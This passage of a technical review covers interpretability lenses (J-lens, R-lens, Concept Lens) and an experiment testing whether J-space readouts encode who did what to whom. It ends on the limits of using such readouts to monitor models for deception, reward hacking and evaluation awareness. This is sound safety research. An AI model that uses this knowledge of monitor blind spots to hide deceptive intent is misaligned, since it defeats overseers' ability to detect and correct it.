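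A separate limitation is that the lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so "prompt" and "injection" appear as two entries that the reader has to connect. A larger vocabulary with an entry for "prompt injection" could fix this, but the list would still not show who planted the injection or whether the model believed it.

### Concepts that need several tokens

The simplest way to build a vector for a phrase is to add or average the vectors of its tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that this gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. The method loses word order within a single concept, just as a bag of concepts loses the difference between "dogs jump" and "jump dogs."

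Concept Lens has two stages. First, it takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first words, and the model completes each one using the original prompt, so "black" may become "black hole". Second, it puts each candidate phrase into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by "The capital of France is Paris." The candidate's vector is the model's average state over that neutral sentence minus the usual state there. The method ranks each candidate against ordinary tokens by how well its vector matches the state under study. Because the model reads the whole phrase in building the vector, word order can affect it.

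Gong and colleagues tested the vectors on 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word into two fragments, such as "air" and "port", and checked whether the new vector was closest to the original word's J-lens vector. This was true in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases across five models, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors made from the fragments alone.

Finding the right concept in a state was harder. The test used 2,400 prompts with an unspoken phrase as the intermediate step, and the phrase counted as found if it ranked in the top ten at any of the middle layers. Concept Lens found the phrase in 36.6% of cases when it started from the J-lens. An earlier extension by Gurnee and colleagues, which needs a prepared list of concepts, found it in 21.7%. Most failures came from the search for candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked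 in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens.

A phrase can also name a relation. Gong and colleagues gave a model two puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". For the contradictory puzzle, Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements", although the answer gave no sign of one. In principle, the same method could compare "the model deceives the user" with "the user deceives the model". But a high score for "black hole" is not evidence that it would rank these two correctly, because "hole black" doesn't describe anything and so isn't a real alternative.

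Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, study models that process both images and text. They represent a concept by a set of tokens and find that larger sets generally make their interventions more effective. A set may capture a concept that no single word names well, but it is still an unordered collection of tokens.

### Replications and disagreements

The reviewer reports replicating several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with an average over only 25 prompts. The reviewer considers the evidence for some kind of working memory strong, but thinks the J-lens only approximates it and will miss concepts and produce false positives. On this view, the lens is better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, and its errors matter more for interventions than for reading.

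In the replication, the list for Qwen also unexpectedly included several Chinese phrases used to ask what something means, each of which is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. They appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or poetry. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The reviewer calls the result preliminary, because steering can also impair a model simply by disrupting it. If the result holds up, the list can sometimes include an operation the model is carrying out as well as the concepts it is using.

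A reader's comment on the review describes a preregistered test with a smaller Qwen model that followed hints without saying so. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on new data, while one based on word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance, so the test did not show that the lens adds anything to reading the text. The commenter had expected the lens to produce false positives on control texts, but it stayed at chance on them.

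One independent test on much smaller models found no benefit from the J-lens. The J-lens ranked GPT-2's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting the next few tokens. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test measured how well each lens predicted output, not whether it could find an unspoken concept like "spider". Still, Gurnee and colleagues studied only large production models and don't know how the J-space changes with size.

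### What the average approximates

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) gives a mathematical analysis that helps explain when the lens works. It shows that the averaged Jacobian equals the best linear prediction of the model's later states if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions.

Whether the average slope matches the slope of the best straight-line fit depends on how the states are distributed. Suppose a state is a single number h, and the later layers turn it into h³, whose slope is 3h². If h follows a standard normal distribution, both the average slope and the slope of the best fit are 3. If h is always close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best fit has a slope of about 1. A concept that is either present or absent can produce two clusters like these, so the two methods may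 differ on the states that best fit a bag of concepts.

When the J-lens and the tuned lens give different results, the J-lens isn't necessarily wrong. The tuned lens learns from correlations, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step. The reviewer explains that a state containing "basketball" also predicts everything the model will later compute from basketball. The J-lens measures the effect of a tiny push along the same direction, which mostly reveals what the state already contains.

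Yan and colleagues found that the linear approximation's errors in Qwen3-8B were largest in the early layers, where the lists are noisy. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size. In some of these pairs, a state affects the output at or near its own position. In others, one position affects many later ones or is affected by many earlier ones. Averaging over only the strongest 10 to 20% of positions made the lens better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

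The text used to fit the lens also affects the readout. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese produce words in different languages from the same state. An English word in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept in English.

### Clearer lists from early layers

Noise in the early layers could mean that they contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails to read what they contain. *R-lens* (Blank et al., 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the final layer, and errors can build up. The R-lens changes three steps of this calculation. It treats the divisor in each normalization as a constant, treats each curved activation function as multiplication by a fixed factor, and splits the credit between the two quantities when a perceptron multiplies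 them.

The last change corrects a kind of double counting. If the two quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each quantity by the slope of the product with respect to that quantity gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. The R-lens halves both amounts so that they add up to 6.

For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens found "basketball" on the word "Jordan" at layer 4, while the J-lens found it only at layer 20. In another prompt, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first on the word "Verona" around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size. In Gong and colleagues' tests, starting from the R-lens raised Concept Lens's success rate from 36.6% to 54.5%. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, so others can repeat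 the comparison.

The changes make the lists clearer, but the R-lens no longer measures the exact effect of a small push, so separate tests are needed to show that it finds what the model uses. Blank and colleagues removed the direction of the intermediate word on 30 questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. This supports the claim that the R-lens directions matter for the answer. It is weaker evidence that the early readouts show steps in the model's reasoning, since "Italy" on the word "Verona" could be a simple association.

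### Sentences in place of lists

Some methods describe a state in sentences. One inserts the state into a prompt and asks the model to explain it. Another, the natural language autoencoder, turns the state into text and rebuilds the state from that text alone, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relations that the J-lens cannot, but require much more computation and may produce made-up details.

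Fluent descriptions of a state are particularly at risk of inventing bindings, such as who deceives whom. Suppose a state contained only "model", "user" and "deceive", with no information about roles. A description would normally still have to name the model or the user as the deceiver, and readers could mistake that choice for information found in the state. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that common word associations can also override the information in a state when a model describes it.

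With an autoencoder, a researcher can swap the roles in the description and rebuild the state from both versions. If "the user deceives the model" reconstructs the state as well as "the model deceives the user", the description is no evidence about who is deceiving whom. If one version reconstructs it better, that is some evidence for that version, although the difference could also arise because its wording was more common in training.

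The reviewer is not fully convinced that natural language autoencoders can reliably detect whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. The autoencoders agree with the J-lens, which is some support for both methods, but both probably rely on the structure of the model's vocabulary, so they could share errors. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the tools to an automated auditor, the J-lens did about as well as the autoencoders in some settings and much worse in others, such as finding reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what was intended). The reviewer doubts some of the reference answers in that comparison because they came from natural language autoencoders.

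### Naming an extracted direction with the lens

A researcher can also apply the lens to a direction, such as a difference of means for deception. Writing this direction as a short sum of J-lens vectors might give "trick", "secret" and "lie". These words describe only part of the direction. In the concept vectors that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the J-space component, which is the part the lens can express as words, accounted for about 6 to 7% of the variance.

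To test whether the words describe the part of the direction that affects the model's behavior, a researcher can split the direction into its J-space component and the remainder, scale both to the same length, and steer with each. Gurnee and colleagues did this for concepts that a model had to name. Swapping along the J-space component put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. But they measured what the model said, and a lens built from the vocabulary should do best on that measure. For a deception direction, the test should measure whether the model deceives. If the remainder produces most of that effect, "trick" and "secret" are poor names for the direction.

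## Whether the Jacobian lens's readout says who did what to whom

"The model plans to deceive the user" is the same bag of concepts as "the user plans to deceive the model", but only the first sentence describes a misbehaving model. Dawlah and colleagues used this pair to motivate a test of the J-space, the part of a state that the J-lens can express as a short list of weighted words. The weights could carry information about roles, as weights of 1 and 0.5 distinguished "dogs jump" from "jump dogs", so the test looked for role information anywhere in the J-space, not just in the listed words.

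### Four sentences about the same two people

The test sentences are about doctors, teachers and drivers, not deception. They come in families of four that share a verb and two people, one of whom is the target. Within a family, the target is either the agent, who performs the action, or the patient, who receives it, and appears either first or second, which gives the four sentences. After each sentence, the researchers added "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The" and compared the model's probabilities for the two people. In the family below, the target is the doctor. The log-odds are log(P(doctor)/P(lawyer)), so they are positive when the model favours "doctor".

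| Doctor's role | Sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | 8.75 |
| Agent | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 8.37 |
| Patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| Patient | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The model gets all four right, though it is less confident when the doctor is the patient.

Other families used clefts (such as "It was the doctor who treated the lawyer"), relative clauses, and datives, in which one person gives something to another. The main set had three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. Each combination of pair and construction had 50 families, for a total of 600 families, or 2,400 sentences.

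Neither word order nor voice alone is enough to find the role. In the table, the doctor is the agent when "doctor" comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one. A linear probe given only separate vectors for position and voice would get at most 75% of such sentences right, because the role is an XOR of the two, which a linear probe can't compute from separate vectors.

Dawlah and colleagues tested the open-weight models Qwen3.6-27B, from Alibaba, and Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, from Google. In these names, 12B and 27B mean 12 and 27 billion parameters, and IT means instruction-tuned. In each model, they took the state from one layer, about three-quarters of the way through, at either the target word or the last token of the sentence.

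### Reading the role from parts of a state

They trained linear probes to tell whether the target was the agent, using four versions of the state at the last token: the full state, its J-space component (a sum of at most 16 lens vectors), the remainder after subtracting that component, and, as a control, the state's projection onto a random subspace of the same rank as the J-space component. Guessing would score 0.50.

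| Version of the state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The states clearly contain the role, and almost all of that information remains after the J-space component is removed. A probe could read the role slightly better from a random 16-dimensional subspace than from the J-space, even though the random subspace keeps on average only 0.3% of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional Qwen state.

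For the two Gemma models, the J-space scored only 0.016 below the random subspace. In another version of the test, the scores of five random subspaces differed by 0.017, so "no better than random" is a safer description than Dawlah and colleagues' claim that the J-space carries less role information. The J-space scores are also somewhat above 0.50. If the 2,400 sentences were independent, guessing would almost always score within 0.03 of that, so the J-space may contain a trace of the role. The test also allowed only 16 vectors, compared with 25 in the original work and in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), so it may have left out some role information in weaker words.

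The random subspace is also an imperfect match for the J-space, because it uses the same directions for every sentence, while the J-space component uses whichever lens vectors fit each state best. That could make the J-space component harder for a linear probe to read, so the researchers tried other probes. One multiplied pairs of numbers in the state, as a probe might need to do if the model stored roles as tensor products. At the target word, it scored 0.522 on the J-space in Qwen and 0.449 in Gemma-3-12B. Varying the penalty on large probe weights raised the J-space's score to 0.645 at best, but the random subspace reached 0.678 to 0.724. These checks make it unlikely that a badly chosen probe explains the J-space's lower scores. The checks across layers are less useful, because their scores were far below chance. At layer 18 of Gemma-3-12B, for example, the J-space scored 0.323 and the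 random subspace 0.322.

### Probes that failed on new pairs of people

Those low scores come from a test of transfer. For the table above, the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same pair of people. When they trained on two pairs and tested on the remaining one, the score at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full state, 0.281 for the remainder and 0.320 for the J-space. Scores this far below 0.50 mean that the probe's answers tended to be reversed. Because this happened for every version of the state, Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing set-up.

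A failure to transfer is not surprising if the model stores roles as tensor products. The difference between "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" is then

W applied to (doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

For the other occupations, the bracket on the left becomes teacher − student or driver − passenger. A direction learned from one pair might therefore be useless for another, even if the model used the same vectors for "agent" and "patient" every time. This would explain scores near 0.50 but not scores of 0.283, unless the bracket for the held-out pair happened to point partly against the others. The scores in the table therefore show that the model distinguishes who treated whom for a given pair, but not that it has one direction for "the target is the agent" that works for every pair.

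A general direction is easier to find at the target word, where the state belongs mainly to one person. There, probes on the full state scored 0.594 to 0.644 on new pairs, and probes on the J-space scored 0.510 to 0.524. These scores are only weak evidence of a modest general role direction that the J-space lacks, because the random subspace scored 0.713 in Qwen, well above the 0.594 for the full state that contains it. The full-state probe probably scored lower because, with thousands of weights, it picks up details of its two training pairs that don't help with another pair. With only three pairs, one unusual pair can also change the average a lot.

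*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units of four models, although some attention heads captured it independently of syntax. The transfer scores are much closer to this finding than the scores of 0.98, which seem to contradict it. The two studies used different models and methods, so comparing them can't settle how strongly language models represent roles in general.

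The timing of the readings may matter more than the type of probe. Both positions come before the question, and a transformer's state can't depend on later text, so the model has not yet been asked about roles when it processes "The doctor treated the lawyer". Gurnee and colleagues found that the same information can be in the J-space or outside it depending on the task. Character counts, for example, appeared there only when the model was asked about them. The test therefore shows that roles are largely missing from the J-space when a model reads a sentence. They might be more likely to appear there when a model is working out a plan to deceive someone.

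The words on the lists are another reason to doubt what the test shows. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the top words included "sentence", "noun", "Passive" and "pronoun", and in Qwen they included "verb" and "ambiguous", all mixed with meaningless tokens. The models may have been treating the sentences as grammar examples. If the people and the action were not prominent in the J-space, the test is weak evidence about whether the J-space binds them when they are prominent.

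### Changing the answer without changing the binding

Probes can't show what a model uses, so Dawlah and colleagues also steered the models. They tried the difference of means between agent and patient sentences, but at the last token it varied too much between samples of sentences, and adding it did not change the answers. They also computed, for each example, the direction in which a small push most raises the score of one person's name relative to the other's, and averaged these directions. In Gemma-3-12B, adding the average direction raised the log-odds of the target by 0.94, and subtracting it lowered them by 0.99. A random direction of the same length lowered them by 0.01.

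The model's answer therefore moved, but this could happen without any change in which person the model represents as the agent. In the doctor's family, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that added 1 to both averages would make the model more inclined to say "doctor" in either case, but the gap would still be 10.25.

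Now suppose a push makes the model treat the doctor as the agent. This changes little in sentences where the doctor already is the agent, but it might raise the patient sentences by 5, from −1.69 to 3.31. The gap shrinks to 5.25. A push the other way might lower the agent sentences by 5 and leave the patient sentences alone, which also gives a gap of 5.25. The binding score is

score = −(change in gap when pushing towards agent + change in gap when pushing towards patient) / 2

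This measure is a difference of differences, because it compares the gap between two kinds of sentence before and after a push. It is 0 for the push that favours "doctor" everywhere and −(−5 − 5)/2 = 5 for the push that changes the role.

The control was a push along the direction for someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef, who has no role to change. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push moved the log-odds by 1.255 on average, but the binding score was −0.181, compared with −0.216 for the absent person. Both scores are negative, so the gap grew slightly instead of shrinking. The corresponding scores were −0.014 and −0.031 in Gemma-3-12B, and −0.0006 and −0.0046 in Qwen, where the push did not steer the answer as it did in the Gemma models. All three results counted as indistinguishable from the controls under rules set in advance.

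A score near zero is weaker evidence against binding than it may appear. Suppose the state has a real role coordinate, 1 for agent and −1 for patient, and the log-odds are five times that number, so the gap between the two roles is 10. Adding 0.2 to the coordinate raises both log-odds by 1 and leaves the gap at 10. The binding score is then 0 even though the push changed the coordinate the model uses. The gap shrinks only if the effect levels off once the doctor is clearly the agent. Pushes that move the log-odds by about 1 could be too small to reach that point, since the natural gap may be about 10. The earlier finding that steering adds steadily to log-odds over a moderate range makes this a serious possibility.

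Asking a second question would help show whether a push changes the role or only favours the word "doctor". If it only favours the word, "doctor" should become a more likely answer to both "Who treated someone?" and "Who was treated?", whereas changing the role should make it more likely for one question and less likely for the other. The averaged direction might well favour "doctor" for both, since the researchers computed it without using the role labels. They also fitted the direction to the full state, and the formula for the push doesn't confine the push to the J-space, so the steering results are not specifically about the J-space.

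### The failed identity swap

Before interpreting their null result, Dawlah and colleagues checked whether their edits through the lens had any effect. They swapped the J-lens components for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", as Gurnee and colleagues had done with "spider" and "ant". The swap should have made the other person a more likely answer, but it raised the probability by only between 0.0001 and 0.0048 in the three models, far below the 0.05 they had required. If an edit can't change which person a state represents, its failure to change that person's role is hard to interpret. The researchers accept that the direction may be irrelevant to binding or the edit may have been too weak. The decoding results don't have this problem because they don't depend on any edit.

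They propose a better check, copying in the state from the sentence with the opposite roles and seeing whether the answer changes. An edit based on roles could serve a similar purpose. McCoy and colleagues used sentences with two clauses and six roles, so they could replace, for instance, only the object of the second clause. If such an edit worked at the layer and position where the lens direction failed, that failure would be more informative.

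A single direction can also fail where a slightly larger subspace succeeds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-3B selects between values from different contexts. Differences of means and other hand-built edits did no better than a baseline of about 0.58, while a learned four-dimensional subspace gave full control of the selection. The steering result for roles is therefore evidence against one simple kind of intervention, and a learned one might still work.

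### One case of damage from ablation

The remaining experiment removed the part of a state that lay along its ten most active lens vectors, then compared the effect on the role question with the effect on a recall question about which of the two people fitted a professional cue. The binding-specific deficit is the share of the log-odds margin lost on the role question minus the share lost on the recall question. For example, if the role margin fell from 10 to 7 and the recall margin from 4 to 3.9, the deficit would be 0.300 − 0.025 = 0.275.

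| Model and position | Deficit, J-space removed | Deficit, random subspace removed | Role accuracy before and after removing the J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, target word | 0.014 | −0.009 | 0.790, 0.768 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, last token | 0.000 | −0.007 | 0.790, 0.792 |
| Gemma-3-12B, target word | 0.273 | 0.101 | 0.883, 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B, last token | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.883, 0.883 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, target word | 0.275 | 0.006 | 0.990, 0.740 |
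| Gemma-3-27B-IT, last token | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.990, 0.991 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT shows a clear effect at the target word, where the 95% interval for the deficit was 0.262 to 0.288. Two other lenses, one of them an R-lens, gave deficits of 0.299 and 0.280, so the result does not depend on one version of the lens. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that their method can detect binding when it is present, and that its absence in the other two models is therefore real.

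That is reasonable for Qwen at this layer, since removing the J-space at the target word disturbed its states about five times as much as removing the random subspace, without hurting the role answers much. Gemma-3-12B's deficit at the target word was almost the same as the larger model's, but its result is undecided rather than negative. The researchers set it aside because recall accuracy also fell and the comparison failed a rule that the two tasks be about equally easy, with accuracies within 0.02 of each other before any edit. The paper gives a recall accuracy of 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B-IT, so if that was also the accuracy before the edit, the positive result breaks the same rule.

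Dawlah and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effect comes from the model's size or from instruction tuning, because they regard Gemma-3-27B-IT as the only tuned model in the set. But Qwen was also post-trained, according to the model card reproduced in *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* and the copy published by Mirai. It has as many parameters as the larger Gemma model and yet shows no effect, so size and post-training aren't enough to produce the effect, even together. The difference could lie between the Gemma and Qwen families, especially if the smaller Gemma's deficit is real, but three models are too few to tell.

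The damage from ablation also doesn't show that the J-space contains the role. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) explains why with small networks whose parts exchange messages. One part has information about who holds the football, and another about where each person is. Cutting the channel between them would ruin the answer to "Where is the football?" whether the message contained the holder's name, which the receiving part then looked up, or the finished answer. The damage therefore doesn't show which of the two was sent.

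He and Wu distinguish the possibilities by transplanting a message from one input to another. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. When the message from the other input is transplanted into the original, the network should output "room" if the message has no effect, "kitchen" if the message carries a finished answer, and "hospital" if the network uses the message to look up Bill in its own memory. In four main models built for the study, the output was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant.

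In Gemma, the J-space component at "doctor" might hold the person's identity, with the role stored elsewhere in that state or at later tokens. Removing the component would then leave the model with an agent it could no longer identify from that position. This would lower accuracy on the role question, but accuracy on the recall question might hold up because the model could use other positions to identify the people present. This explanation would also fit the J-space's chance-level scores for role at the target word.

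Transplanting J-space components between sentences could test this explanation. In "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", the model has already read the verb when it reaches "doctor". An experimenter could replace only the J-space component at "doctor" with the one at "doctor" in "The lawyer treated the doctor", then ask the model who gave the treatment. If the J-space carries the role, the answer should move towards "lawyer". A second test would instead use the component at "nurse" from "The lawyer was treated by the nurse", which should move the answer towards "nurse" if the J-space carries the person's identity.

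### What a monitor can miss

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared yet. Dawlah and colleagues limit their conclusion to the agents and patients they tested and leave open what would happen in realistic monitoring. Still, the decoding results are a good reason not to expect a J-lens readout to show who is deceiving whom. The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues designed to replace the J-lens, doesn't solve the problem because it also returns a ranked list of words.

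The practical effect depends on how common the harmless case is. Suppose users try to deceive a model in 1 of every 100 conversations, and the model tries to deceive a user in 1 of every 10,000. A monitor that responds equally to both would flag about 100 attempts by users for each attempt by the model. Raising the alarm threshold would not improve this ratio, because it would remove both kinds of case at the same rate.

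A word list can be more useful for detecting whether a concept is present. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict whether a test model would output a particular marker. An extended set of words had a median AUROC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.531 for Anthropic's readout. The extended set's scores ranged from 0.516 to 0.821. The result depended heavily on the choice of words and the kind of text, even though the task didn't require identifying who did what to whom.

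Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for review, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, but they don't claim that it is sufficient for monitoring. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens's readout included "secretly" and "trick". A reviewer who sees those words still needs another way to find out who is tricking whom. Probing the remainder of the state is promising, because probes could read roles from it almost perfectly for a known pair of people. A probe for deception would need training examples in which the model deceives the user and others in which the user deceives the model, with word order and voice varied in both. Because the role probes failed on new pairs, a probe trained on doctors and nurses may not work for models and users. Propositional probes, which match people to attributes, would also need a way to distinguish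 the deceiver from the deceived.

A researcher who wants to call a direction "the model is the deceiver" should test it with two questions, "Who is deceiving someone?" and "Who is being deceived?" If adding the direction makes "the model" a more likely answer to both, that would mean the direction promotes the word whatever the role. The results would support the name only if "the model" became a more likely answer to the first question and a less likely answer to the second.
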